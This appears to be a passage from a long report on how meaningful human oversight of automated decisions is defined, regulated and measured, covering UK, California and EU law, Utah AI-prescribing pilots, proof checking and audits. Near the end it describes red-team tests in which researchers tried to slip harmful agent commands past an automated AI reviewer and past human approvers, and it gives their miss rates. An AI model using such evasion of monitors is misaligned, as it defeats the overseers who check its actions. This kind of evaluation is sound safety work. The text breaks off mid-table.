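British statute now addresses what makes human involvement more than a formality. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as amended) with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they apply to decisions from 5 February 2026.

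Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or likely behaviour. Article 22B still restricts solely automated significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For these, an organisation needs either explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. For most other data, Article 22C allows full automation with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

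Article 22D lets a minister make regulations declaring that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. Parliament must approve the regulations. A minister could use them to rule out token review in, say, recruitment, or to declare that a quick look is enough.

The change gives companies less reason to add a reviewer in name only, because a company that admits its process is fully automated can usually keep using it. According to a law-firm summary published by Chambers, employers can either accept that the process is automated and provide the safeguards, or redesign it so that the human involvement is real. But the safeguards cost money and invite complaints, so some employers will still prefer to say that a person decides.

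Well before the new law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, said in 2019 guidance that reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They should have the "authority and competence" to go against it, and they should weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors. According to Data Protection Report's (2019) account of the guidance, they should also be confident that overriding the system will not get them into trouble. The ICO published new draft guidance on 31 March 2026, which the law firm Stevens & Bolton says gives organisations clearer expectations.

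Existing practice is hard to measure because organisations classify their own systems and report on their own checking. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the draft's likely effects, cites a survey in which only 1 per cent of British businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead. In another survey, 84 per cent of organisations using AI said that they checked its outputs, and 67 per cent reported significant checking. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that when the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software, it found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. The survey respondents and the employers are different groups, so the findings don't contradict each other, but the employers'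 case shows why a regulator should not rely on questionnaires alone.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a stricter standard. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence" of a person in the process does not make human involvement meaningful. The committee wants a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must also be allowed to act on that view and have the practical power to do so in the time available.

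Taken literally, the committee's standard is very demanding. The surest way to meet it is to have reviewers decide before they see the software's output, which loses much of the time the software saves. The standard is only a recommendation, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond passed with no commitments.

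### California's three requirements

California's privacy regulator completed its own rules in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces a person if a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement", and the rules define that involvement. The reviewer must:

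- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A business that fails any of these must notify people before it uses the technology, give them access to information about how it works and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

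These requirements are more definite than the British word "meaningful", and an employee who doesn't know what a score of 62 means clearly doesn't meet them. But they set no minimum time for the analysis and don't require anyone to show that reviewers catch mistakes. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially *facilitates* a human decision, but the regulator dropped that wording. As a result, a recruiter who reads the software's ranking, glances at each CV and follows the ranking may fall outside the rules.

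### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

An organisation cannot escape the EU AI Act's oversight duties by adding a person, because they apply to high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

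- understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system as the instructions describe and suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk. The two articles depend on each other, because a well-trained nurse can override a system only if it has an override and her manager allows her to use it.

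Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item on the list because, judging by the experiments described earlier, warnings do little to change how people check. A provider could meet this requirement with an on-screen warning that doesn't change the overseer's behaviour.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second checker helps less when both are likely to make the same mistakes. If each checker wrongly accepts 40 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. If the same likeness fools both, or the second checker can see that the first has agreed, the figure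 could be close to 40 per cent. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

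### What a reviewer needs

In "On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight" (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues propose that effective overseers need the power to affect the system and its results, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Oversight fails if any one of these is missing. For example, radiologists cannot protect patients from the software's errors if they are unable to change the report, even when they know the software is wrong, or if they have only the software's summary to go on.

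Human review can be worthless if the reviewer lacks time, even when every other condition is met. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. The doctors were qualified and had the authority to approve claims, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

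A reviewer can also lose independence without any pressure from an employer. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care. After long use, her sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the system's predictions. She can still overrule it, but she now looks for danger where its past predictions have led her to expect it. A hospital could have someone who does not use the system review a sample of the same patients.

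People check more willingly if finding an error doesn't count against them. A bank that sets its loan officers a daily target and queries every override makes it easier for them to agree with the system, even if it officially encourages them to use their judgement. Crick cites Johann Laux's work on motivation, which shifts attention from the individual reviewer to the institution and its incentives.

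### Approving each case and supervising the system

People use "human in the loop" for two different jobs. Strictly, a human in the loop must act before any decision takes effect, like a manager who signs every dismissal. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when something goes wrong. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. The two are easiest to tell apart if you imagine the person falling asleep. Work stops if the system needs approval, but every decision goes through if the person only has a veto.

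Replacing "acts if you approve" with "acts unless you object within a minute" makes inattention dangerous in a new way, because the system now goes ahead if the person says nothing. The change can look like a small step towards more automation, and an older scale of automation levels puts the two next to each other.

Approvers and supervisors also need different information. An approver needs the applicant's file and enough time to read it. A supervisor needs error rates, complaints and results broken down by group, along with the authority to change or stop the whole system. As in the experiment with the biased hiring model, a recruiter who approves rejections one by one may find nothing wrong with any of them. A supervisor could see the pattern of bias in a monthly table but not know which rejected applicants should have got the job.

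Baum and Laux argue that the wording of the GDPR's Article 22 suggests a person who approves decisions, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires a supervisor who is prepared and able to intervene. They think good supervision may protect people better than an approver who accepts everything without scrutiny. Their reading fits most of Article 14, except its rule that nobody may act on a face match until two people have confirmed it. For that technology, the Act requires both approval and supervision.

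One person can both take part in a process and judge it from outside, though Baum and Laux warn that taking part makes the judging harder. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose dividing oversight into layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many scans, and a compliance officer can order retraining. Some systems act too fast for live correction. Nobody can veto a car's emergency braking decision, but an engineer can set the sensitivity beforehand and revise it after reviewing what happened.

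### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a technology and public policy researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that better definitions will not fix these policies. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers on particular risk-scoring tools from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

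Green's first objection is that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, since a person already makes the final decision in areas such as sentencing and child protection. Discretion often makes things worse. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be right three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The policies that require meaningful human input do not define it, and he finds that the usual ways of providing it have a poor record. People with the power to override tend to use it badly, explanations can make them trust wrong outputs more, and instructions to consider everything do not fix automation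 bias.

His second objection is that the policies make bad systems acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more objective than its staff and then, when critics attack it, reply that its staff have the final say. Green's best example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult the COMPAS reoffending score when sentencing. The court relied on the judge's discretion as a safeguard, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and those cases need a better safeguard than an assurance that the score made no difference.

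The same policies can shift blame down to the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the software also blamed its users. The chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives could have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to buy the software.

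Green therefore proposes institutional oversight. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it must justify the choice in writing. Some uses should be off limits however accurate the technology becomes, and Green would include police face recognition among them. For the rest, the agency must ask how much the decision calls for individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

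| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Before an agency has people work with the algorithm, it must show that they can do so. Green suggests cheap experiments with members of the public, then laboratory tests with the officials who would use it, and monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body must approve the agency's report before the system goes live. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, under which departments publish a report and the city council votes on it.

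The argument about blame is strong, however good or bad people are at checking. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Green says that judging a prediction is harder than making one, which may be true of predicting reoffending but is false when a program cites the contract clause behind each statement. On average, people working with AI also do better than people working alone, so an agency that cannot fully automate a decision may still gain from combining the two. Green's scheme allows any such combination that passes its tests.

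Green's alternative also has weaknesses. City councillors may understand a vendor's accuracy figures no better than the officials do, and a majority may approve a system that mostly harms a minority. Green's red lines are meant to prevent the worst of this, but people disagree about where to draw them. His proposal also covers only government, while banks and employers, which have no electorate to consult, make many of the decisions that worry people.

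### "Humanwashing", and the reply

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which a company makes a product sound better for the environment than it is. The phrase makes literal sense in robotics, where a person can join a circuit that carries sensor readings to a controller and instructions back to the motors. A loan decision has no such circuit, because information about the applicant goes in and a decision comes out. Wilson and colleagues also point out that keeping a colleague "in the loop" normally means keeping them informed, without expecting them to act. A company can therefore use a phrase that suggests control to describe someone who only receives notifications.

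Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whether the person helps to train the system or takes part in live decisions, what effect that person is meant to have, and what evidence there is of it. If there is no evident effect, they call the claim of human involvement humanwashing. These are good questions for a buyer to put to a vendor. But Wilson and colleagues go too far when they suggest that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The analysis they cite found that people combined with a superior AI tend to do worse than that AI *alone*. If a hospital replaces a poor model with a good one, staff using the new model may fall further short of what it could do alone but still make fewer mistakes than before.

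Gaube and colleagues reply, in effect, that the problem is badly designed oversight. They agree that oversight can create an illusion of control when people have responsibility but no means of preventing harm. They propose designing the job deliberately, by choosing and training particular people, dividing the tasks between them, and giving them suitable tools and time. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, a much harder test than whether somebody was present.

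This reply works only for organisations that run the test. Gaube and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, so a company cannot follow a set procedure and assume it will work. In practice, their position is closer to Green's than it seems. They differ mainly over what should happen in the meantime. Green would require the agency to prove its case before launch, which is safer where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty or their child.

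### What an organisation could measure

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is easy to collect but hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping outputs, or that they are carefully checking a very accurate system. If reviewers change 1 per cent of outputs, they may be catching every error when the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but they are catching at most one error in twenty when it is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

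A higher rate can be worse. Suppose a system gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers and 20 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Answers changed | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Changes 20 answers at random (on average) | 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 39.2 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same override rate, and the random one does more harm than the one who approves everything. Green criticises regulators for treating frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, because this rewards pointless disagreement. The ICO's 2019 guidance was more careful. According to Data Protection Report, it said organisations should flag reviewers who both routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

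To learn more, an organisation has to check cases that its reviewers approved. Suppose they handle 10,000 cases and override the system in 100, and 80 of those overrides turn out to be right. A second person, who cannot see the system's answer or the first reviewer's, then decides a random 500 of the 9,900 approved cases, and an expert settles any disagreements. If 5 of the 500 approvals were wrong, about 99 errors probably got through. The reviewers therefore caught about 80 of 179 errors, or 45 per cent. With only five errors in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 70 per cent, so an organisation that wants a precise figure needs a larger sample or planted errors.

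The same sample can show whether the software alone or the second person alone would have done better than the two together. An organisation should also break the results down by group, because reviewers may correct the software's mistakes for some applicants and not for others. Where there is no agreed right answer, as with many decisions about parole or child protection, the organisation cannot calculate a simple catch rate, but it can compare reviewers with one another and follow what happens to people afterwards.

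Records of the time and effort each decision takes help to explain override rates. Some American agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, which may prevent careless ones. But if agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a form and a meeting, a low override rate may mostly reflect the extra work.

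## What can support trust when people cannot check every output?

If a company's software makes a million decisions a year, its staff cannot carefully check them all. They can check a few hundred, and simple arithmetic shows how useful that is.

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose a checker examines 300 decisions picked at random and finds no errors. The software may still make some, because the sample could have missed them by luck. If it gets a fraction p of its decisions wrong, a random decision is right with probability 1 − p, and all n decisions in a sample are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the p at which such a lucky sample would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

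(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. For a sample of 300, the formula gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 1 per cent on the error rate. If the true rate were higher than that, a sample of 300 with no errors would be unlikely.

This assumes that the checker notices every error. If she notices a fraction s of them, she will report an error on a random decision with probability p × s, and the bound rises to 3/(n × s). A checker who notices half of all errors gets a bound of 2 per cent from the same 300 decisions. In the emissions experiment described earlier, workers caught only 31 per cent of the errors that broke the reporting rules. If checkers like them found no such errors in 300 decisions, up to about 3.2 per cent of decisions could still contain one. Checkers who could not recognise that kind of error would learn nothing about how common it is, however many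 decisions they read.

Random samples are a poor way to find rare, severe errors. If one decision in 100,000 kills somebody, a million decisions a year will cause about ten deaths, but a sample of 300 has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including a fatal one. Even a perfect checker would have to examine 300,000 decisions and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 100,000. An organisation can find more of these errors by sampling more heavily where a mistake could kill and by investigating every complaint. That works only if somebody has guessed which decisions are dangerous, or if the people harmed realise it and complain.

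The bound also holds only under conditions like those in which the sample was taken. A clean sample from March is weak evidence about June if the supplier updated the model in April or the applicants have changed. Fraud weakens the evidence further, because a fraudster can keep submitting false applications until one gets through and then send many more like it.

### Utah's staged pilot

In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes acne treatments, something the state normally reserves for licensed clinicians. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), doctors check less as the pilot goes on:

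- **First 100 patients:** two physicians independently review every prescription before the patient gets it.
- **Up to 500 patients:** the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- **After that:** a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the software passed to a clinician.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage slightly differently, as covering about the next 500 patients.

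The order is sensible because doctors can stop early mistakes before they reach patients. But the numbers are too small for us to learn much about serious harm. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the upper bound on the rate is 3 per cent, and with 500 patients it is 0.6 per cent. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would still be about a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 500. The pilot's narrow scope is the main protection against serious harm. The AI may prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that anything else goes to the company's clinicians.

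The agreement target is harder to interpret because the physicians review a prescription that the AI has already written, so automation bias may increase their agreement. The figure would be more informative if they wrote their own prescription before seeing the AI's.

The monthly sample will be small at the start. If Nolla treats 300 people in a month, the physician checks about 30 prescriptions, and finding no errors in them only limits the likely error rate to below about 10 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take ten such months. The pilot lasts twelve months, and its first two stages take at least twelve weeks of that. Reviewing every side effect helps, but a patient whose rash the software mistook for acne might have no side effect to report.

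Utah has set stricter targets for a company called Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions and must refer patients who show signs of suicidality or mania. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests. It then needs more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000, which allows at most nine disagreements.

An older pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic has handled renewals since January 2026, has results. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that after five months, physicians had agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended. That rate would not meet Nolla's target or Legion's. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, which does not mean they thought the renewal was wrong. The AI passed 28 per cent of requests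 to a physician without recommending renewal, and physicians thought nearly a third of those referrals were overcautious.

Utah's status report, on the page for the Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. A practitioner was still authorising every request, so the record can't show how the AI would perform alone.

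Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has a different worry about the Doctronic pilot. She warns that once a health system has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start. Nolla's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), partly guards against this by requiring all parties to sign written approval for any amendment to the company's plan. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

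### Relying on something that nobody understands

People may not need to understand a system if its test results are good enough. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies people's moods. They prescribe both because patients who take them do better. Andrew Ng makes the same comparison in *Building Trustworthy AI* and suggests that rigorous testing could earn trust for opaque algorithms, as trials do for drugs.

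In "Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?" (2021), Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output if the process that produced it usually gives correct results. Evidence for this can come from checks that the software does what its designers intended, tests of how well it handles small changes in the input, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that a justified belief does not settle what the doctor should do. Even if a model reliably forecasts that surgery would extend a patient's life by a year, the patient may not want it.

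Understanding how a treatment works can also mislead doctors, which strengthens London's case. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. The reasoning was plausible, because survivors with these heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs did make the heartbeats less frequent. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned patients to one of two such drugs or a placebo. By the time of its 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Doctors would have avoided prescribing these drugs if they had waited for the trial instead of relying on a mechanism they could follow.

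Much AI, however, does not meet the standard set for medicines. A drug trial records what happens to patients, whereas developers often test a model only by comparing its outputs with old records. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk would have done well on such a test. A model may also be less accurate elsewhere than its developer's figures suggest. "External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients" (2021), by Andrew Wong and colleagues, examined an alarm that hundreds of American hospitals were using to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the alarm was much less accurate than its developer had reported. It missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients.

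A supplier can also change a model overnight, whereas a drug remains the same molecule. The case for relying on an opaque system is therefore strongest when someone independent has measured outcomes for the version people will use, in the place where they will use it. A vendor's accuracy figure falls far short of this, while the Swedish breast screening trial comes close.

### A stricter standard for machines?

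People who object to opaque models usually accept human decisions that are also opaque. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues made this point in "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?" (2019). They argued that critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and that some proposed rules would require more transparency from software than any judge or loan officer could provide. People justify decisions to one another by citing beliefs and aims ("I thought you couldn't afford the payments"), and they aren't expected to explain what their neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give reasons at this level too.

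Psychologists have good evidence that people can invent the reasons they give for their choices. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning features found only in the face they had rejected.

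So it is hard to defend a rule that bans software for lacking an inner transparency that people also lack. There are still reasons to ask more of software in some respects. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants who come to her desk, but a colleague may decide the next case differently. If every branch uses the same model, its mistakes fall on the same kinds of applicant everywhere, and they cannot get a different decision by going to another branch. People also have much less experience of how models go wrong than of how other people do. They have long known, for example, that a tired doctor is more careless and that an official may favour a friend.

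Asking for more evidence about a model than about a person does not seem an unfair double standard when evidence about the model is easier to get. If an employer can rerun a model on a thousand altered applications to look for bias, it might reasonably do so, even though it could never test a recruiter that way.

### What a reliable instrument cannot promise

Test results can justify reliance. Whether they can also justify trust depends on the earlier distinction between being disappointed and being let down. Koskinen (2023) applies this distinction to research in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*.

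No scientist in a large team can check everything that colleagues contribute. A biologist may lack the training to follow a statistician's work. According to a widely held view that Koskinen accepts, such a team can produce knowledge only if its members trust one another in a moral sense. The biologist counts on the statistician to be honest and careful, and the statistician could betray her by faking a result. Peer review, training and good records act as checks on this trust, but scientists must also place some trust in the reviewers and record-keepers. An AI system cannot take responsibility for its work, so researchers can rely on it but cannot trust it in this moral sense.

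Scientists have long relied on instruments they don't understand. As Koskinen reconstructs the usual answer, this is acceptable if somebody else understands the instrument, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. A chemist need not understand a spectrometer if a trustworthy engineer does. With a large learned model, there may be no such engineer. Koskinen considers several ways out, including treating the researcher and the AI as a single extended agent for which the researcher takes responsibility, and finds that none is easy to reconcile with the view that science depends on trust.

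This is a good argument that a test score cannot replace a trustworthy person, but a less convincing one that the person must understand the model. A hospital physicist could promise to test a scanner's software every month on fresh cases, publish the results and switch it off if the error rate passes 2 per cent. She can keep or break that promise without knowing how the software works, and her colleagues would be right to feel betrayed if she made up the figures. However, she cannot vouch for how the software reached any one result. That matters little for a predicted protein shape that a laboratory can test next week, but much more for a refused loan applicant who wants to know whether the refusal was fair and has no such test.

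### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is the field where machines can best replace human checkers, because a computer can check every step of a proof instead of a sample. In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that this would never persuade anybody, because mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues, find simpler versions and use the result in other work, which tends to expose mistakes. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would do this with formal proofs that a program is correct, because those proofs were long and dull. They thought a programmer who came back after several hours to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED" would have little reason to feel reassured.

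Mathematicians received something very like that in November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper and roughly 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). An internal version of the company's model Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and produced the Lean version, and researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI's proof came less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

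The conjecture concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

- determinant: ad − bc
- permanent: ad + bc

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of many products, and they differ only in that some of the determinant's terms have a minus sign. With 20 rows there are about 2.4 billion billion terms. A shortcut gets the determinant in a few thousand operations, because the minus signs let most of the work cancel. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications, because the number of operations must eventually outgrow every fixed power of the number of rows.

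A mathematician who uses Lean writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small core program then accepts each step of the proof only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it, so people can safely rely on a proof written by a model that nobody understands. Only the core program has to be right, and it is small enough for experts to inspect. Lean had checked every step of Anthropic's proof before any mathematician had read all of it.

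People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. For example, suppose an author wants to prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, but accidentally defines "even" as "divisible by 4". Lean will still accept a proof, because multiples of 4 also add up to multiples of 4, but the theorem will only cover multiples of 4. 新智元 warns that a formal version of VP ≠ VNP could similarly leave out a condition or swap a definition. The author can also add an assumption without proving it, so a reader should use Lean to list the assumptions on which the theorem depends.

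VP ≠ VNP contains a trap of this kind. Anthropic's paper covers every field, which roughly means every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. In some of these systems 1 + 1 = 0, so adding and subtracting are the same, and the permanent equals the determinant and can be computed just as quickly. For those systems the theorem has to concern a different polynomial, and a person reading the formal statement should check that it does. This takes expertise, but it only requires reading the definitions, which are usually a small part of the file. Having two proofs also helps. Two companies each wrote the conjecture in Lean, so a wrong definition would go unnoticed only if it appeared in both, although two models that learned from the same textbooks might make the same mistake.

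De Millo and colleagues were therefore wrong about the steps, at least for proofs like these, but right that a theorem needs a community to decide what it is good for. Researchers began assessing this within days. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, cites a New Scientist report in which Tom Gur of Cambridge called the work a powerful tool whose range still needs study, and Varun Kanade of Oxford said the better-known P versus NP problem will need new methods.

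Machine-checked proof is much less useful for most decisions about people, because nobody can write down exactly what a correct decision is. A bank could prove that its model never lowers an applicant's score when her income rises and nothing else changes, but not that the people it refused would have failed to repay, because that depends on facts outside the model. Proof works better for engineering properties. In "Reluplex" (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks in an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions. For example, they proved that a network would never give certain advice when the other aircraft was in a certain position. These proofs take the positions as given, so they don't rule out errors caused by a faulty sensor.

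### Outside audits

An audit can check what a proof cannot, such as whether a system works equally well for different groups. The best evidence that audits can change a product comes from audits of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later for "Actionable Auditing" (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women.

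Buolamwini and Gebru chose their own targets, built their own test and published the results without asking anyone. Audits that companies arrange for themselves have a weaker record. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. For "Null Compliance" (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these audits on the websites of 391 employers and found 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the missing audits do not prove that anyone broke the law. This discretion is a serious flaw, because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result.

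Utah avoids part of the problem by vetting the outside auditors who may receive Nolla's data. Auditors can also look for trouble deliberately instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample. Outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses, though the state judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. An honest patient might never encounter these weaknesses, so a random sample of requests could easily have missed them.

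Auditors need to keep some tests secret, because a company that sees them all can fix those particular failures and leave similar ones in place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such audit. Apollo Research tried to get harmful actions past an automated reviewer, shared some of its successful attacks so that Anthropic could improve the reviewer, and then retested the reviewer with attacks that Apollo had kept back. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but let through about 2 per cent of those that the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

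### AI systems that review other AI systems

That reviewer exists because people had largely stopped reading what they approved. Claude Code is an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users clicked "approve" so often that they "stop paying close attention". Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93 per cent of requests early on. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97 per cent. Many users had also switched off at least some of the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

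Most of the approved commands were probably harmless. To see whether people would stop a dangerous one, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

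The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, so real users may do better than 13.6 per cent, but they would have to do far better to match the reviewer. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

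One might expect a person and a program together to catch nearly everything, because they would make different mistakes. The test results suggest otherwise:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
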